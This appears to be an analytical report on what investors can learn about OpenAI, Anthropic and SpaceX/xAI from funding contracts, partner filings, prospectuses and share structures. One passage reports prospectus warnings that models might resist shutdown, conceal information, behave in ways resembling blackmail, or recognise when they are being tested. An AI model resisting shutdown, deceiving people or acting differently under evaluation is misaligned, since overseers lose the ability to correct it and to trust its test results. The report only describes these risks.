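In 2022 the SEC was planning to count the people behind the funds in every case. Several academics and one of its commissioners thought it clearly had the power. The law professor Alexander Platt disagreed in *Legal Guardrails for a Unicorn Crackdown* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). He found that Congress had rejected at least four attempts to give the SEC explicit authority during the 2012 reform, and that in 1963 the SEC had asked Congress for a count of record holders. The rule in force in August 2026 still treated an organisation as one holder.

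On 30 September 2026, the SEC asked for comments on treating accountants, financial planners and anyone who passes a new exam as accredited investors. National Law Review's *SEC Considers Expansions to the Definition of Accredited Investor* describes an exam of about 75 multiple-choice questions, open to any adult. The change would let more people invest in private developers. It would also make registration less likely, because people who passed the exam would no longer count towards the limit of 500.

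Even if OpenAI registered, the pension fund would not get answers to all its questions, because OpenAI, like Alphabet, would not have to describe its datasets or training compute.

### What private investors learn, and why they keep it

Large investors in a private company usually negotiate information rights. The template contract published by the National Venture Capital Association, a US trade body, gives major investors annual and quarterly accounts, a budget and the right to question managers. It also lets the company withhold trade secrets, which would probably include the exact mix of data used to train an AI model.

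When a private developer sells new shares, it typically states in the purchase agreement that it knows of no infringement of other people's rights, except for cases listed in a confidential schedule. Investors buying those shares may therefore see a better account of possible copyright claims than any Alphabet shareholder does.

Some investors also get a seat on the board, or send an observer who can listen but not vote. Microsoft had an observer at OpenAI from late 2023 until July 2024. Others sign a side letter, a separate agreement that gives a single investor extra rights. A pension fund could use a side letter to ask for a yearly summary of safety tests.

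Delaware law gives direct holders of OpenAI's stock two more rights. A stockholder with a proper purpose can inspect certain corporate records, though a 2025 amendment largely limited this to formal documents such as board minutes. OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, which has to balance profit against a stated public purpose, so it must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has pursued that purpose. The report could cover safety in detail, but the law does not require the company to publish it.

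Investors rarely pass on what they learn. Their contracts require confidentiality, and Regulation FD, which limits selective disclosure by listed companies, doesn't apply to private developers. Investors who hope to sell at a higher price also gain nothing by publicising a weak test result. OpenAI has additional leverage because it controls investors' access to its confidential information. In testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Altman said that OpenAI had told investors with such access that they would lose it if they made non-passive investments in competitors.

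The information that becomes public is mostly financial. The press obtained figures from OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, and Quartz (2026) reports revenue of $13.07 billion, total costs of $34 billion and a net loss of $38.5 billion. Costs exceeded revenue by about $21 billion. Financial Express links the other $17.5 billion or so of the loss to changes in OpenAI's corporate structure, but without the notes to the accounts, a reader can't check that or separate the cost of training models from the cost of running them.

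Neither OpenAI nor any investor has announced funding for the company that is conditional on safety results. The closest known arrangements involve Microsoft, which is OpenAI's partner and customer as well as an investor. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. Their October 2025 agreement also provided for independent experts to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence, because some of Microsoft's commercial rights depended at the time on whether it had. Both arrangements let Microsoft, or experts acting under the contract, see what the models could do, but neither gave other investors any information.

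In 2023 a group of venture capital firms that included General Catalyst signed softer, voluntary commitments to encourage start-ups to assess the risks of their AI. Investors who wanted firmer terms from OpenAI would have had a good opportunity in late 2026, when it was struggling to fill a funding round.

### What listed partners reveal

OpenAI does business with many listed companies, and their filings contain some of what it doesn't publish.

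Microsoft owns enough of OpenAI to record a share of its profit or loss. In the quarter to September 2025, this reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion. Microsoft put its stake at about 27 percent after the reorganisation that October, and at 32.5 percent before the dilution from recent funding rounds. Dividing the $3.1 billion by these stakes implies that OpenAI lost roughly $11.5 billion or $9.5 billion that quarter. The true loss was probably larger, because the $3.1 billion is an after-tax figure. This method stopped working the next quarter, when Microsoft reported a gain of $7.6 billion from OpenAI as a result of the reorganisation.

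Microsoft discloses more about compute in its filings. At the end of 2025, OpenAI accounted for about $281 billion, or about 45 percent, of the $625 billion of future revenue that Microsoft had under contract with commercial customers. The OpenAI figure covers several years, and Microsoft did not split it between training and serving.

Chip suppliers sometimes give physical quantities. In October 2025, AMD told investors that OpenAI had agreed to deploy six gigawatts of its chips, starting with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026. That is ten times the 0.6 gigawatts OpenAI says it used in total at the end of 2024. But an agreement doesn't guarantee that the equipment will be installed. Nvidia and OpenAI announced a ten-gigawatt plan in September 2025, and Nvidia warned in its next quarterly report that there was no assurance of a definitive contract.

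Lenders usually disclose little, but a listed borrower has to describe its large loans. The cloud company CoreWeave, which rents computing to OpenAI, announced three contracts with it in 2025, worth up to $11.9 billion, $4 billion and $6.5 billion. That July, CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion to pay for equipment for OpenAI, at about four percentage points above a benchmark interest rate. Outsiders learned the value of the contracts and the size and price of the loan, which again is compute data measured in dollars.

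Listed publishers that sell training data also disclose some information about it. IAC, which then owned the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith, reported that licensing revenue rose by $4.1 million in the third quarter of 2024, or about $16 million on an annual basis, mainly because of a deal with OpenAI. An investor could collect such figures to estimate what OpenAI pays for data, but they exclude the material OpenAI did not license, which is what the pension fund is worried about.

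Listed shareholders are the least informative route to private developers. According to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT owner OpenAI may delay IPO until 2027 on tech stock volatility* (2026), the Japanese investment group SoftBank has committed about $65 billion to OpenAI, and its shares fell by as much as 12 percent on 26 June after a report that OpenAI might delay its listing. SoftBank reported a stake of about 11 percent at the end of 2025, so a cut in OpenAI's valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion would reduce the value of its holding by about $16.5 billion. SoftBank's accounts help outsiders follow what OpenAI is worth, but contain nothing about its compute, data or safety tests.

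None of these routes supplies safety results or gives outsiders much leverage. Shareholders can file a proposal at Microsoft asking about OpenAI's models, but Microsoft can reply that it doesn't control OpenAI and has promised to keep OpenAI's information confidential.

### Whether private developers publish less

Private developers already publish a good deal, which is the best objection to the whole argument. OpenAI releases reports on the safety tests of its main models, and the EU and California apply their AI laws to both OpenAI and Alphabet. Listed companies have not always done better. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish a report on it. But OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

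The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index allows a broader comparison. It scored 13 developers out of 100.

| Developer | Status when scored | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Listed | 95 |
| Writer | Private | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Private | 66 |
| Anthropic | Private | 46 |
| Google | Listed | 41 |
| Amazon | Listed | 39 |
| OpenAI | Private | 35 |
| DeepSeek | Private | 32 |
| Meta | Listed | 31 |
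| Alibaba | Listed | 26 |
| Mistral | Private | 18 |
| xAI | Private | 14 |
| Midjourney | Private | 14 |

The average scores are poor evidence that listing makes developers more or less open, because the order changes with the companies included. The five listed developers average 46 and the eight private ones 37, but without IBM the listed average falls to 34. Among the best-known American developers, the listed ones lead again, with Google, Amazon and Meta averaging 37 and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI averaging 32.

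What a developer sells may matter more. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, whose lawyers and compliance staff want to know what is in a product before they buy it. These customers can insist on an answer even if they own no shares in the developer.

On safety, the private developers were ahead. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers on their practices as well as what they disclose. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+. Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta and xAI each got a D.

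So the pension fund can't assume that a private developer publishes less than a listed one, but it has fewer options if a private developer stops publishing. OpenAI and Google could both drop their voluntary reports next year, but the fund could raise the matter at a shareholder meeting only at Google's parent. Anthropic and xAI have both moved into listed ownership since these scores, so each developer's disclosures can be compared before and after the change.

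## What listing changes: SpaceX and Anthropic

In September 2026, outsiders had to rely on a leak to learn how much Anthropic had promised to spend on computing. Reuters saw a confidential draft of the prospectus and reported at least $518 billion over a decade. Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October but left the total blank. MarketWatch added up the individual deals and estimated up to $807 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. A week later, Anthropic amended the filing to include a figure of $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

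The three totals differ partly because they count different things. Anthropic had no duty to tell the public any of this until it decided to sell shares. Its listing in November and SpaceX's in June test whether going public lets investors put pressure on a company, which most of them have no means of doing at OpenAI.

### What Anthropic's prospectus revealed

Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion of the total within 12 months. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026, when it took in $16.96 billion.

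The September draft also gave the terms of the largest deals, which CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported.

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | Largely not |
| Google | $111.1 billion | It must pay the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | $110 billion | It must pay the difference if it spends less |
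| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Mostly, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft |

A deal with AMD worth more than $20 billion makes up the rest of the $518 billion. By late October the commitments had risen to about $114.5 billion for Google and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*.

These terms are most useful to lenders, who can also see who else would share a loss. In one $63 billion deal, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* explains that if Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover the difference between 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount and what the equipment sells for. If $40 billion is outstanding and the equipment sells for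 $20 billion, Broadcom pays $9 billion ($29 billion − $20 billion) and the lenders lose the remaining $11 billion. This protection gives the lenders less reason to ask Anthropic about anything that might make it default, including its training data.

The prospectus also contains an item that large listed developers usually withhold, the split of computing between serving customers and everything else. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* works out from the filing that:

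- serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion
- free access to Claude cost at most $640 million
- training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude cost at least $5.93 billion

An equity analyst can use this to see that Anthropic's half-year revenue of $16.29 billion easily covers the cost of serving its customers, and that most of the computing bill pays for future models. Profits therefore depend on how much Anthropic chooses to spend on those models.

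Investors also learned that Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none exceeded 10 percent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Revenue was $33.24 billion, so those five spent an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. A customer that large could probably get an answer about training data more easily than a pension fund could, since Anthropic warns that some large customers might reduce their spending or leave.

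### What Anthropic still does not disclose

Anthropic treats its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not explain how it divides that resource among them. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD but does not disclose each supplier's share or Anthropic's capacity in gigawatts.

An investor can still use the spending to calculate a rough ceiling on training compute. Suppose the $5.93 billion paid for the equivalent of H100 chips at $2 an hour, or about 3 billion chip hours. At 989 trillion operations a second and 40 percent utilisation, those chips would perform about 4.2 × 10^27 operations. The total would halve at $4 an hour and double at $1. Even the right total would cover several models, failed experiments and Anthropic's internal use of Claude, so an investor could not tell from it how much computing went into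 training any one model.

The Hong Kong prospectuses of Zhipu and MiniMax also give investors more information about finances than about models. MiniMax spent $180 million on research and development over nine months, or $20 million a month, including staff. Anthropic spent about 50 times as much per month on computing for training, research and internal use alone. These figures show the difference in scale, but investors can't use them to compare training compute without knowing what each company paid for its chips.

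Listing helps least with the pension fund's question about training data. The fund gets a clearer idea of whether Anthropic could afford a copyright judgment, but it still needs the training-data summary that the EU's AI Act requires, or a lawsuit, to work out who might bring a claim.

Anthropic is more forthcoming about the dangers of its models than about its test results. In the September draft, it warned that models might resist being shut down, conceal information or behave in ways "resembling blackmail", according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It also acknowledged that a model may know it is being tested, a "significant limitation" of its safety assessments. This disclosure helps investors interpret the test results Anthropic publishes elsewhere, but it omits how often the problem occurs and which results it affected.

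Readers disagree about how frank these warnings are. The Indian Express points to a passage on "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the October version closely and concluded that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He thinks it wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Both readings are plausible, because a prospectus is meant to persuade people to buy shares as well as warn them.

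In the draft, Anthropic did not disclose how much it spends on safety research. It had said in a September blog post that 6 percent of its computing for AI research and development went to safety during a sample week in July. If that share applied to the whole $5.93 billion, safety would have received about $360 million in six months. This estimate is crude, because one week may not be typical and the $5.93 billion includes other internal uses. Anthropic published the 6 percent figure voluntarily, as a private company could also have done.

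### How control of Anthropic works

Anthropic has five share classes, and the public can buy only one, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains what each class does.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote a share | Yes |
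| N | Mainly business partners | None on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 percent of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

The single Class F share keeps 50.1 percent of the votes however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. Class A shareholders together have the other 49.9 percent.

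Suppose a shareholder asks for a report on training data, every share votes, and the founders oppose the request. If 32.5 percent of Class A votes favour it, roughly the independent support at Meta in 2026, the official result is 0.325 × 49.9, or 16.2 percent. Even if every Class A vote favours it, the request fails with 49.9 percent. Support could hardly get that high, because the founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options, according to Financial Express.

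The founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so four of them can settle any ordinary vote. Outside investors can affect the outcome only if the founders are deadlocked, for example if one left and the other six split evenly. The Class F share then generally follows the Class A vote, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. If 60 percent of Class A votes favoured the request, the Class F share would divide in the same proportion and the request would pass with 60 percent.

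Board elections offer investors even less leverage. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three. An investor unhappy about training data at Meta can at least withhold its votes from the directors responsible, but it could not protest this way against the directors Anthropic's trust elects, because they do not need Class A votes.

The trust might favour disclosure, since its trustees have no financial stake in the company and Anthropic wants them to have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. But they do not manage the company or set its strategy, so they would have to act mainly through the directors they choose. Before the listing, loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust's governing agreement was not public. Mowshowitz thinks the trust is better suited to good governance in general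 than to AI safety, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

### Protection from the market, and its price

Anthropic argues that safe development may require decisions that cost shareholders money. Daily Sabah reports that the company has said it needs to concentrate control to reduce the risks of AI. In the draft seen by Reuters, Anthropic describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If directors delayed a model's release because it failed a safety test, shareholders could not vote them out.

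Anthropic warns that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders, and that the structure limits the influence of institutional investors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Investors could have known this before buying shares, so they would find it hard to complain that they were misled about it.

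A company can be protected from short-term pressure and still answer shareholders' questions. Shareholders who ask for a summary of safety tests may want the company to be more careful, but the Class F share blocks them as effectively as it blocks those who want faster releases. The Straits Times gives the example of Meta, which opposed shareholders' proposals on children's safety for years and agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the subject. The shareholders had identified a risk that turned out to be expensive, though the settlement doesn't prove that their proposals would have prevented the harm.

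Another objection concerns the founders. NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* argues that a close group with shared beliefs is prone to groupthink, and that seven people with about $20 billion each in the company have a strong interest in its growth. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. That would still leave each with about $4 billion, so the pledge weakens the financial objection but doesn't remove it, and it doesn't address groupthink.

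Formal control may also matter less in a crisis than it appears to. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, notes that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and he returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Anthropic's trust has the legal power to replace most of the board, but it has not had to use that power against the wishes of the staff and the largest investors.

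Before the shares went on sale, SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, published a letter urging caution about Anthropic's IPO. Demand was still strong enough for Anthropic to raise the price and sell more shares than it had planned.

### SpaceX and Texas law

SpaceX's control terms are simpler and stricter. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered the public Class A shares with one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten. Musk would hold about 82.4 percent of the votes after the offering, slightly less than the roughly 85 percent the press reported. Class B shareholders elect a majority of the board by themselves, so Musk chooses those directors through his Class B shares and the rest through his overall majority.

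The table compares the two companies, assuming that every share votes and the controlling holders oppose the request. The last three rows apply the federal thresholds for filing a request again.

| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible support | 17.6 percent | 49.9 percent |
| Support needed among other votes after one vote | 28 percent | 10 percent |
| After two votes | 85 percent | 30 percent |
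| After three or more | Impossible | 50.1 percent |

If a request won as much support from independent shareholders as at Meta, investors could resubmit it twice at Anthropic but only once at SpaceX. SpaceX could also make filing harder by adopting Texas's minimum shareholding requirement for proposals.

Texas law can limit lawsuits as well. Since 2025, a listed Texas company has been able to set a minimum holding, of up to 3 percent of its shares, for shareholders who want to sue directors on the company's behalf. At SpaceX's offer price, 3 percent was worth about $53 billion. Even Norway's wealth fund held only 0.05 percent. The same law restricts access to emails and text messages when shareholders ask to inspect company records. Those messages could show what directors knew about a model's safety.

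Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue if they believe the directors of a public benefit corporation have failed to balance profit with its public purpose. Listing can make such a suit easier to bring. Shareholders in a private company need at least 2 percent of its shares to sue, which would have cost about $22 billion at Anthropic's offer price, but once a company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough. These cases are hard to win because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest. But the pension fund could now afford to bring one, and a court might order Anthropic to hand over documents.

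Most of what SpaceX's filing discloses about compute is financial. The company directed about 60 percent of its 2025 capital spending, or about $20 billion, towards xAI, according to an article on the news site techyes. Investors can't reliably infer from this how much computing xAI uses for its own models, because SpaceX rents some of its capacity out. The forum thread *SpaceX S-1*, posted by cachecow, quotes a passage in which SpaceX says Anthropic will pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at its Colossus data centres.

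Because both companies listed in the same year, investors could see this arrangement from both sides. Three years at $1.25 billion a month comes to $45 billion, but the September draft of Anthropic's prospectus listed possible spending with xAI of up to $84.5 billion. The companies may have expanded the deal over the summer, or the larger figure may include optional capacity. An analyst working for an investor in either company would want to ask which explanation is correct, since SpaceX could lose most of this revenue with 90 days' notice.

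SpaceX also had to describe xAI's legal and regulatory risks. The regulatory news service MLex called the disclosure one of the most comprehensive inventories of such risks from a large generative AI platform, when Anthropic and OpenAI had not yet listed. This was a real gain, especially since xAI scored only 14 out of 100 in the 2025 transparency index. A list of legal risks can help investors ask better questions about safety, but it doesn't replace test results.

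### Reports, lawsuits and votes after listing

The largest change for both companies is that they must keep reporting. Anthropic's first annual report is due by the end of March 2027, and investors can then check whether the company still separates the cost of serving customers from its other computing costs. SEC rules do not require that split, but analysts will notice if Anthropic drops it and can ask about it in public.

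Listing also makes false statements riskier. Private investors can sue over fraud, but they normally have to show that the company intended to deceive them or was reckless. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, people who bought shares in an IPO can sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement without proving intent or recklessness. Their damages are limited by the offer price. An investor who paid $83 for an Anthropic share has no loss to recover under this section while the share trades at $97, but could claim up to $10 if it fell to $73.

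This protection covers what a company says in its registration statement, so it gives the pension fund more reason to believe Anthropic's figures but no right to more of them. Companies can also try to use clauses that send investors' claims to private arbitration, where less information usually becomes public. The SEC said in September 2025 that it would no longer hold up listings over these clauses. Many lawyers think a Delaware law passed that year prohibits them, but Texas has no similar ban.

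On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. In the September draft, Anthropic had told investors that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive. If it later released a model too soon, a court would probably consider Amodei's promise too general to support a claim by shareholders. They would have a much stronger claim if Anthropic had falsely stated that a particular model had passed a particular test.

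Shareholders gained votes but have little prospect of winning one. The federal rule requires them to hold shares for at least a year before filing a proposal, so someone who bought on the first day of trading must wait until 12 June 2027 at SpaceX and 19 November 2027 at Anthropic. The SEC may have abolished the rule by then. Until they can file, shareholders can write to directors, vote in board elections that others control, or sell.

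Selling is the only option that a listing opens to everyone, but neither company depends much on any single buyer. Index funds will have to buy both companies' shares when the shares enter the main indexes, regardless of what the companies disclose. Anthropic also has little immediate need for more money. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, received about $79.4 billion from the IPO, and sold another $26 billion of shares privately. That totals about $237 billion, more than three times the commitments due within a year. Investors had the most leverage over the price just before the IPO, when Anthropic was asking for the money. Their leverage will grow again as more of the $895.4 billion in commitments falls due.

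Bond investors may have more influence. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one level below investment grade. Since Amodei wants an investment-grade rating, a rating agency that asked for details of possible copyright claims would have a good chance of getting them, though shareholders might not.

### The first weeks of trading

SpaceX sold its shares at $135 in June. On the first day of trading, they opened at $150 and closed 19 percent above the offer price. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, 34 percent above their offer price of $83, and closed at just over $97. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, notes that US share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day.

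The similar first-day gains cannot show whether investors reward disclosure, because the companies differ in almost everything else. A company and its banks also help set the offer price, so a large first-day gain may only mean that they set it too low.

The price also moves too much for investors to detect the effect of a single disclosure. Anthropic's shares fell about $14 between the first trade and the close, without any new information about its models. A second $1.5 billion copyright settlement would cost about 8 cents a share. Analysts disagree by far more than 8 cents. Morningstar estimated Anthropic's fair value at $92 a share, while the research firm Melius set a two-year target of $155.

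The 980 million shares Anthropic sold in its IPO are about 7 percent of those outstanding. Most existing holders cannot sell for up to 180 days, and the founders and largest holders must wait up to a year. But about 3.6 billion shares, nearly four times the number sold in the IPO, can come onto the market earlier. A fall in the price as those shares arrive would be weak evidence of what investors think of Anthropic's disclosures.

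In the first weeks, investors bought Anthropic's shares without getting a usable vote, a list of data sources or a figure for any model's training compute. OpenAI therefore has less reason to offer investors more when it lists. The pension fund's next good opportunity may come in March, when it can compare Anthropic's annual report with the prospectus and ask about anything that has been dropped.
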